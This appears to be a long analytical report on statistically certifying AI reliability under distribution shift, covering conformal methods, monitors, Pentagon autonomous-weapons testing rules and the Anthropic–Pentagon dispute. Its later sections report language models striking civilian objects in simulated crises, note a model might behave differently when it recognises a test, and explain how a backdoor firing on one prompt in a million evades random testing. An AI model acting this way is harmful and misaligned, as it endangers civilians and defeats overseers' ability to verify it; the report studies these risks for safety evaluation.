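That margin is far too wide for life-or-death targets. To certify an error rate of 0.1%, the developer would need about 1.5 million accepted cases with no mistakes. The exact binomial formula, from which the 3/n rule is derived, requires only 2,302 at the same 90% confidence, so the choice of formula matters a lot at low error rates. Neither formula's guarantee holds if the accepted cases stop resembling the calibration cases.

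### Known and unknown shifts

A developer who knows how the mix of cases will change can correct for it with a weighted form of conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues published in 2019. The method weights each calibration case by how common that kind of case is in the new conditions divided by how common it was in the old ones. If 10% of the calibration patients were over 65 and half of the new clinic's patients are, each older patient counts five times and each younger one counts about 0.56 times. The developer then calculates the 90% cut-off from the weighted scores.

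This restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the same symptoms still mean the same disease. It can't help with a group that is missing from the calibration data. If the data included no children, for example, reweighting the other patients wouldn't make up for their absence. Rare groups also make the result fragile, because here a tenth of the patients carry half the weight.

For shifts that nobody can describe exactly, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues worked out in 2023 how much of the guarantee could be lost. They use the "total variation distance", the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event, such as "over 70, feverish and has sepsis". With independent cases and equal weights, the share of correct lists falls by no more than about twice the average distance:

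coverage ≥ target − 2 × average distance

At a distance of 2%, a 90% guarantee falls to 86%, which many users could accept. A 99.9% guarantee falls to 95.9%, so the permitted error rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 41 in 1,000. Keeping it below 2 in 1,000 would require a distance under 0.05%.

Giving recent cases more weight reduces the loss when conditions drift slowly. But the distance is defined over events that include the true diagnosis, so a hospital can't calculate it from unlabelled records. The same obstacle applies to λ in the Ben-David bound.

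### How many cases a model must decline

Even when conditions stay the same, a target can be out of reach unless the model declines many cases. Kotte gives the minimum share:

declined share ≥ (base error − target) / (1 − target)

The base error is the model's error rate when it answers every case. The formula follows because each of those errors falls in either an accepted case or a declined one. Errors among the accepted cases may not exceed the target, and errors among the declined cases can't exceed the number of declined cases.

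The largest model Kotte tested had a 24% error rate when picking out names in news stories. To reduce the error rate among its answers to 10%, it must decline at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of cases. Out of 1,000 cases with 240 mistakes, declining 156 cases that would all have been mistakes leaves 84 mistakes in 844 answers. A model with a base error rate of 5% and a target of 0.1% must decline at least 0.049/0.999, or 4.9%, of cases.

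The second result assumes a perfect ranking, in which the model declines only cases it would have got wrong. Real confidence scores mix right and wrong answers, so real results will be worse. The table estimates how much worse, assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width and that there is no sampling error.

| Ranking of cases by risk | Declined, from 24% error to 10% | Declined, from 5% error to 0.1% |
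|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 15.6% | 4.9% |
| AUROC 0.95 | 18% | 53% |
| AUROC 0.80 | 42% | More than 99% |
| Guessing | 100% | 100% |

A mediocre ranking can be enough to meet a moderate target, but not a strict one that requires the model to remove 98% of its mistakes, including those it made with high confidence. The best score in Kotte's experiments had an average AUROC between 0.60 and 0.82, depending on the dataset. For most datasets, this score came from asking the model the same question ten times and measuring how often the answers agreed.

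Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, using six open models and targets between 5% and 20%. The best method certified 80 of them. The guarantee assumes that test data come from the same source, and on such data none of the 80 exceeded its target. Most of the failures to certify occurred because the models' base error was above the targets, averaging between 33% and 80% on seven of the eight datasets.

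The result was very different when Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, for instance moving from news stories to social-media posts. The fixed threshold missed the 10% error target on 14 of 16 transfers. This was a severe test. The base error on every new dataset was at least 40%, so even a perfect ranking would have had to decline at least a third of the cases. The result doesn't show that a mild shift would do the same damage, but someone relying on the fixed threshold would have had no warning from it that the target had become so hard to reach.

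Kotte also tried a method that adjusts the threshold after each answer. It too missed the target on 14 of the 16 transfers, at all seven adjustment speeds. The method controls mistakes as a share of all cases, including those the model declines to answer. If a model answers 20 of 100 cases and gets 10 wrong, its error rate by that measure is 10%, although half of its answers are wrong.

### Methods that refuse to certify

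*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) treats refusal to certify as a valid result. Its procedure aims to guarantee both a maximum error rate among the answers and a minimum share of cases answered. It uses labelled cases from the old conditions and unlabelled cases from the new ones, and issues a certificate only if it can support both guarantees.

Liu and colleagues tested the procedure in 1,024 simulated situations. It certified 583 when given the exact weights that describe the shift, but only 8 when it had to estimate them. It never issued a false certificate. On a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, it issued no certificate. Liu and colleagues also prove that no procedure can do this reliably for every shift when given only an upper limit on the weights. The drop from 583 to 8 gives a fair idea of how much a guarantee depends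 on knowing the shift, which developers seldom know exactly.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) certify a separate threshold for each set of conditions for which they have labelled data. Their system switches to a more cautious threshold when conditions look unfamiliar, but they state that no guarantee is possible for shifts nobody has seen. Their certified score still exceeded the 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, compared with 9 to 14 for ordinary conformal lists when the model answered only if the list had one entry.

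The system also tracks how often the model gives each answer. If it suddenly diagnoses twice as many heart attacks, something has probably changed. This check works without the correct answers, and it caught 95–99% of the changes in the mix of cases that other detectors missed. Like the boundary monitors in aircraft, it can't detect a change that doesn't affect what it measures.

### Monitors that learn from mistakes

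If a system quickly gets feedback on whether each answer was right, it can keep a guarantee up to date with a method that resembles betting. The method starts with a stake of 1 and places a bet on each answer that the error rate is below the target. With a 10% target and a moderate bet, each right answer multiplies the stake by 1.05 and each wrong one by 0.55. If the true error rate is 10% or more, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten. A stake of 10 is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below the target.

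This bet stays valid however often people check the results, whereas ordinary tests become unreliable if people check repeatedly and stop when they like what they see. For the 10% target, 48 right answers in a row are enough. A 0.1% target requires 4,607 in a row with the same size of bet.

Kotte ran a monitor of this kind on the 16 transfers, and it never broke the target, because it declined whenever it couldn't certify its answers. On easier data, it answered 65–97% of cases. But it received the correct answer for every case, including those it declined. Kotte proves that no monitor that gets feedback only on the cases it answers can guarantee meeting the target under every possible shift. Before it starts answering, such a monitor has no evidence about current conditions, so its first answers could all be wrong.

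Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, designed a monitor for models that keep learning while in use. Their example is a hospital chatbot that answers clinical questions and gets weekly updates. The hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of doses, drug conflicts and references to guidelines. The check is immediate, so the monitor always has fresh evidence. In their comparison of ten methods, the monitor was the only one that both kept its guarantee and kept answering in every test.

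The guarantee covers only what the software can check. An answer can recommend a permitted dose and cite a real guideline but still be wrong for the patient, and Khosravi and Huo say such harms need other safeguards. A hospital with a fast, dependable check could simply withhold every answer that fails it. The guarantee also includes an allowance for chance, which shrinks with the square root of the number of released answers. Ignoring constants, this allowance falls to 0.1% after about a million answers.

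### Why the feedback is often missing

A driverless taxi records a collision within seconds, but dangerous mistakes in medicine may take much longer to discover. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, for example, researchers had to wait for interval cancers to appear. Suppose a model handles 200 patients a day and a change raises its error rate to 1%. If outcomes take 30 days to arrive, the model will have made about 60 mistakes before the monitor can detect the first.

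Treatment can also hide whether a warning was right. If a sepsis alarm goes off, the doctor gives antibiotics and the patient recovers, the alarm may have prevented sepsis, or the patient might not have developed it anyway. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so untreated sepsis did not count. An alert could also prompt the orders that made it look correct. The number of sepsis cases stayed near its historical level, which suggests that this effect was small. Running both versions silently would have been the best check, but the hospitals depended on the alarm and could not turn it off.

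Feedback is also likely to be missing where a model works alone. If an X-ray model declines a scan, a radiologist reads it and the hospital gets an answer, but nobody rechecks a scan the model clears unless the patient comes back. A hospital can get some of this feedback by sending a random sample of cleared scans to experts, much as Utah plans to do with prescription renewals. But at a 5% sampling rate, it takes 60,000 decisions to collect 3,000 reviewed cases, and conditions may change again before the hospital reaches that number.

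When a single mistake can kill, a monitor that learns from mistakes can't guarantee that it will prevent the first death from a given cause. Some mistakes have to happen before it can learn to prevent later deaths from that cause.

### What a developer could claim today

Several of these bounds could go into an envelope claim now, provided that the claim includes their assumptions.

| Bound | What it requires | Use in a claim today |
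|---|---|---|
| Failure rate from fresh local cases | Correct answers for cases from the stated conditions | Yes, for those conditions |
| Conformal risk control | The same, plus a confidence score that ranks cases well | Yes, with the share of cases declined |
| Weighted version | The new mix of cases, and symptoms that still mean the same disease | Yes, if the developer can defend both |
| Ben-David and Barber bounds | Correct answers from the new conditions | As a reason to retest, without a number |
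| Continuous monitor | Prompt and reliable feedback, including on declined cases | Only where that feedback exists |

For strict targets, an exact count of failures on fresh local cases is the most dependable method. The abstention floor is useful even earlier, because a developer can calculate it from the base error in a few minutes and abandon a target that would make the model abstain on too many cases.

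A claim for the sepsis alarm could be specific. At the University of Michigan, the alarm, set at a threshold of 14, caught 60% of the cases the researchers counted, with a 95% interval of 57% to 62%. The researchers chose that threshold to give 60% on the same patients, so the hospital would have to confirm the figure on later patients. The claim would then name the hospital, the definition of sepsis, the exclusion of first-hour patients and the model version.

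The guarantee would also need to state when it lapses. A new laboratory test, a merger with another hospital or an unfamiliar disease should each return the alarm to silent testing until the hospital has new results, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply. Someone must have the authority to make that change quickly. Michigan had a committee with this authority. Nurses' complaints about too many alerts prompted it to pause them between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

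## Testing rules for autonomous weapons

Unlike a hospital's sepsis alarm, a weapon that picks its own targets faces an enemy who tries to fool it, and a trick may lead it to kill the wrong people. The US military's rules for such weapons require something close to an operational envelope, including evidence that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts, but they don't specify how often the weapon may be wrong.

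### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator once it is switched on. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets an operator has selected. The directive covers both kinds, but not cyber weapons, mines or systems that aren't weapons.

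Testing must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against "adaptive adversaries" who take practical countermeasures. The weapon must also complete each engagement within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. The table compares the directive with the seven parts of a complete envelope claim.

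| Part of the claim | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Realistic operations against an adapting enemy, within limits of time and area |
| What counts as a failure | Mainly an "unintended engagement": force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, or unacceptable collateral damage |
| Maximum failure rate | "Acceptable levels" |
| Statistical confidence | "Sufficient confidence" |
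| Check that detects leaving the conditions | Monitoring for changes in the environment, the data and the use |
| Action on leaving | Break off, or ask the operator |
| Version tested | The approved design; a substantial change needs a new review |

The limit on area was new in 2023. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the first version of the directive in 2012, concludes in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the Pentagon can't field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. These limits are the easiest part of the envelope to test, because a weapon can check a clock and its own position unless someone jams its satellite signal.

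A weapon can be in the right place at the right time and still attack the wrong target. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) imagines a commander who sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The swarm could search the area for individual tanks, but nobody would have confirmed that any it found belonged to the formation the commander approved. It is unclear whether the directive would allow the search.

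The 2012 text required testing to "ensure" that a weapon would function as anticipated, whereas the 2023 version requires testing to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will. Scharre calls this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no amount of testing can ensure that a complex system will work. But what counts as "sufficient" depends on who is judging. A requirement such as 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 would set a definite standard that a weapon could fail to meet.

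### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before it is fielded. At the second review, the officials verify that testers assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

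An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change beyond what the officials approved. On paper, this is stricter than Utah's agreement with Doctronic, which lets the company keep improving its system during the pilot.

Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment and not people;
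- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive's testing rules still apply to exempt weapons, and the waiver clause doesn't mention those rules.

Outsiders can't tell how well the review works. An official confirmed in 2022 that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered a full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that, after the 2023 update, officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed. As a result, there is no public example of evidence that reviewers considered sufficient.

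### A standard without a number

The directive requires a Pentagon under secretary to oversee the creation of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but it contains no threshold itself. Scharre expected this work to help settle how safe an autonomous weapon needs to be.

There are decent reasons not to set one acceptable failure rate for all autonomous weapons. A gun that shoots down missiles heading for a ship is very different from a drone that hunts vehicles near a town. Holding fire can also kill people, if the missile then hits the ship. The directive therefore defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", and distinguishes this from never firing. The United States has defended similar vagueness about human control. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use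 of force", and Tan cites a 2016 US statement that the phrase is deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the environment.

These arguments count against setting a single number for all weapons, but they don't rule out a separate number for each. Aviation regulators face a similar variety of hazards and set limits according to severity. Without any number, officials decide what is acceptable after seeing the results, possibly while commanders are asking for the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) similarly complains that the directive doesn't make clear what level of human judgment is "appropriate" or who determines it.

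The Pentagon could set a maximum failure rate for each weapon before testing begins, and classify it if publication would help an enemy. The limit would have to reflect how many chances the weapon will have to fail. To show that an anti-tank drone attacks fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it sees, testers would need about 3,000 varied encounters without an attack. But if the drone sees 50 civilian vehicles on each flight, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean an average of one wrongful attack every 20 flights.

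### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar to find aircraft and missiles and fires interceptors at them. Like the Navy's Aegis system, it has several modes with different degrees of autonomy. During the invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles covered many types from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which answers a coded radio query, was not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had concentrated on recognising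 generic threats rather than false alarms.

On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Between the two incidents, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar after cockpit instruments warned that the radar was targeting the F-16.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It judged the system a success against ballistic missiles and traced the friendly-fire incidents to several weaknesses. The identification equipment performed badly, as it had in exercises. Batteries also had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace because air-defence systems shared too little information. Patriot was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more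 oversight and control.

Automatic operation makes sense under a heavy missile attack, when people would be too slow to respond. Patriot met few missiles and many friendly aircraft. Suppose a system detects every missile but also mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. If it sees 1,000 missiles and 10,000 friendly aircraft, about 1% of its alerts are false. If it sees ten missiles and 10,000 friendly aircraft, half of its alerts are false. The system would distinguish missiles from aircraft equally well in both cases, but operators who had learned to trust its alerts during heavy attacks would be badly misled when missiles were rare.

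The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units, which could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, two shoot-downs amount to one failure per million. Testers would need about three million observations without a failure to show that a system fails less often than that.

A Patriot battery that defends a base under an operator's supervision would probably qualify for one of the current exemptions from senior review. The exemption relies on the operator to step in before the weapon does unacceptable damage. As with MCAS, somebody would have to test whether real crews can recognise a false alarm in time, with the displays and training they get.

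### An enemy who changes the conditions

Patriot misidentified the Tornado without any interference from Iraq. A capable enemy would look for such errors and cause them on purpose. Distribution shift usually arises by accident from where and when people use a system, but in war the enemy has a reason to create it.

Suppose a drone's camera model misses one missile launcher in 1,000, and every miss involves the same unusual pattern of netting. A test on 3,000 ordinary launchers would give a fair estimate of the failure rate. Once the enemy discovers the weakness and covers all its launchers with that netting, the drone misses every one. The test accurately measured an average over conditions that the enemy was free to change. An enemy needs to find only one of a neural network's worst inputs, and testers can't list those inputs in advance.

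An adversary can also cause a weapon to attack friendly forces or civilians. Ruben Gallego, a US senator and Marine Corps veteran, raised this risk in a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Such an incident could lead a host country to restrict US bases or flights, so an adversary has a motive to manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing one.

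An enemy can exploit even a cautious fallback. If a weapon breaks off its attack whenever it detects unfamiliar conditions, strange-looking decoys may be enough to stop it. Referring the decision to an operator requires a radio link, which the enemy can jam.

Testers can respond by hiring a "red team" to play the enemy, with time and money to study the weapon. If ten separate teams each spent a month trying to fool it and all failed, the chance that the next team of similar skill would succeed could still be as high as 26%, according to the formula behind the 3/n rule. A real enemy may have more time, and captured weapons to experiment on. Any claim based on these tests has to list the countermeasures that the red teams tried, and any new one has to count as outside the envelope.

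The directive partly addresses this by requiring a new review when expected countermeasures change substantially and weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly. But every reprogrammed version needs new evidence. In a war where tactics change every few weeks, commanders will often have to choose between a tested version that the enemy has learned to defeat and a new one that has had little testing. Automated tests can quickly check whether an update has broken an existing safety feature, but they don't show what the enemy will try next.

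### Language models that choose targets

Researchers have also put general-purpose language models in charge of simulated forces. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. The models chose what to strike over several turns. All three models attacked civilian objects, which breaks the rule in the laws of war that forces must distinguish them from military ones.

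Llama 3.1 made an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, while Gemini 2.5 made 0.90. The models chose more harmful strikes as a crisis went on, with the average civilian casualty value rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A benchmark of single questions would not have shown this increase.

An experiment like this can show that a type of failure is possible and compare models under the same conditions. It is also an easy way to rule a model out. If a model bombs civilian objects in a simple simulation, its developer should have to explain why it would behave better in a real command post.

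A good result would be much weaker evidence. With 30 simulations per model, even a perfect record is consistent with a failure rate of 9.5% per simulation. The crises were invented, so their mix of targets is a poor guide to a real war. A model might also recognise that it was in a simulation and behave differently. A military would add its own instructions, data, software limits and human reviewers, which could make the whole system safer or more dangerous than the model alone. The same limits apply to later benchmarks of military decisions, such as WARBENCH and ARMOR 2025 (both 2026). All three models in the 2025 experiment are now well behind the leading ones.

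### The school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, involved large-scale use of AI in targeting. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, a military system made by the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

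Press reports that cite US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, Newsweek reported. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

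So the public doesn't know whether a model recommended the school as a target, and nobody can fairly use the strike to estimate a model's error rate. All the reported causes could also be true without contradicting Palantir. If the latest image in a file shows a military building that has since become a school, software can read the image correctly and still produce the wrong target. If 1% of the entries in a target database are out of date, a flawless model that processes 1,000 entries would pass on about ten bad targets.

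Human review may not catch such errors. An analyst who checks a recommendation against the same old image will probably agree with it. The analyst is more likely to catch an error by looking at a new image or another source, but that takes time, and 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Planners may have prepared many of those targets long before, but targets prepared that early have the same problem of old data.

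An envelope for a targeting system would have to cover its data and its users as well as its model. It could set a maximum age for the latest image of a target, require a second, independent source, and limit how many targets one analyst reviews in an hour. The age limit is simple to enforce, because software can check the date on an image and block the recommendation if the image is too old. Testers could plant known errors in the files, such as a clinic listed as a barracks, and count how many the whole process fails to catch.

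Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't require any of this of Maven, because it governs weapon systems and Maven gives information to people who choose targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Tan similarly wants the directive to cover AI that proposes plans to commanders. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that allows greater use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which cites documents seen by Bloomberg.

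### The overdue rewrite

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Trump on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The review was under way in July. The deadline passed on September 3, and no new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Senate bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law and require incident reports.

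The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions", which fits the idea of an envelope. Its definition of robustness goes further and includes maintaining a level of performance outside the intended operating conditions. That is a sensible aim in war, where the enemy chooses many of the conditions. But a commander who expects a weapon to work outside its tested conditions has less reason to withdraw it when those conditions no longer hold.

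### Who checks the tests

Evaluators' independence is especially important when testing standards use words like "sufficient" and "acceptable." Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or in combat. The office reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. Under Directive 3000.09, it evaluates whether the autonomous weapons on its oversight list have met the testing standards.

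In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a large cut to the Pentagon's operational testing office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the cut by saying that redundant and non-essential functions slowed the delivery of weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the order left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader.

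The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programs. The cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", according to a passage quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

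A critical letter from members of Congress (U.S. Senate, 2026) cites more of GAO's figures. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and weapon programs on the oversight list from 265 to 173. The number of programs per civilian post therefore rose from about two to nearly six. The office also lost its outside analysts, and for about two months its staff couldn't access the central store of test data those analysts had managed.

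The office's coverage is lowest for fast-tracked weapons. In February 2026, it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programs in the Pentagon's "middle tier" for rapid development. GAO identified a concern that the armed services might use this route to avoid operational testing. The directive still requires the services to test their own weapons, but they also want those weapons in the field. Boeing's employees faced a similar conflict of interest when they approved parts of the 737 MAX for the FAA.

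The pressure to field autonomous weapons is growing. A Pentagon memo of November 30 called for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating on October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Outsiders will also find it harder to learn how well the weapons perform, because all of the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31, 2026.

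## The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute and the two kinds of limit

The Pentagon decides for itself which autonomous weapons have passed enough tests. In early 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the language model Claude, tried to keep part of that decision by refusing to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It objected to the weapons mainly because current models make too many mistakes, which is a capability-based limit that better evidence should lift. Because it objected to the surveillance mainly on principle, that refusal is a policy-based prohibition and would stand regardless of the evidence.

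### The refusal

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that eventually allowed offensive cyber operations but always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, Pentagon officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

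On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", which excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and made it formal on March 3.

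OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later reached the press.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth wrote publicly that the military must have access to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, and he accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. His argument was about who decides how the models are used, and it doesn't depend on any plan to put Claude in charge of a weapon. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either of the two purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, explains the practical worry in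 *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He says that if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on, commanders can't be sure what they will be able to do with it.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, set out the security case in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also said that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

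Michael's other example was an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

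During the lawsuit, Anthropic refuted the claim about disabling Claude by showing that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. Government lawyers then relied more on the argument that Anthropic, which trains each new model, could change the behaviour of future versions before delivery. At a hearing in July, they argued that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

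That argument is partly right. Suppose someone hides a behaviour in a model so that it appears on one prompt in a million. A test of 3,000 random prompts would have about a 0.3% chance of triggering it. Random testing measures the rate of ordinary mistakes well, but it is bad at finding sabotage.

But the difficulty applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. If officials can't tell how a model will behave, they will struggle to show the "sufficient confidence" that Directive 3000.09 requires before that model may choose targets. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before approving it, and the government did not explain in its record why those tests would miss a harmful change.

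### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The 2010 law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. She also noted that Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract the day after the formal designation and wrote that they were "very close here", which was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Lin set aside the designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic.

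On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. That designation rests on a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the definition requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old ones forever. Katsas also cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In his view, the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions.

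Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", and she read the word as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, saying that a lawful process would have considered the specific risks of the two uses Anthropic refused (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed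 three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the petition by early December, so the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to use in a weapon. The appeals judges accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" with Anthropic without the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude. Defining an operational envelope would require much of that examination, because a model can be safe for summarising intelligence but unsafe for choosing targets.

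### A reliability limit without a test

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gives different reasons for the two refusals. His refusal on fully autonomous weapons is a capability-based limit. He writes that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but it had not accepted.

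Amodei calls mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". The government can legally buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations, and he worries that AI could combine these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. A more accurate model would make this problem worse.

The reasons for the two limits overlap a little. In the negotiations, Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is an ordinary error. In court, the company said that giving up its essential limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Test results don't change values, so a Pentagon official could fairly have asked whether Anthropic would really lift the limit on weapons after a good result.

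Amodei's statement doesn't settle this, because he names no test, failure rate or set of conditions that would be enough. He says autonomous weapons need "proper guardrails" but doesn't define them. The court's account of the emails mentions Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", but no standard that Claude would have to meet. Anthropic may have been right that Claude was nowhere near ready, and a company can say that an aircraft is unfit to fly before it has worked out the exact standard. But without a standard, the Pentagon had no way to show that the limit should be lifted.

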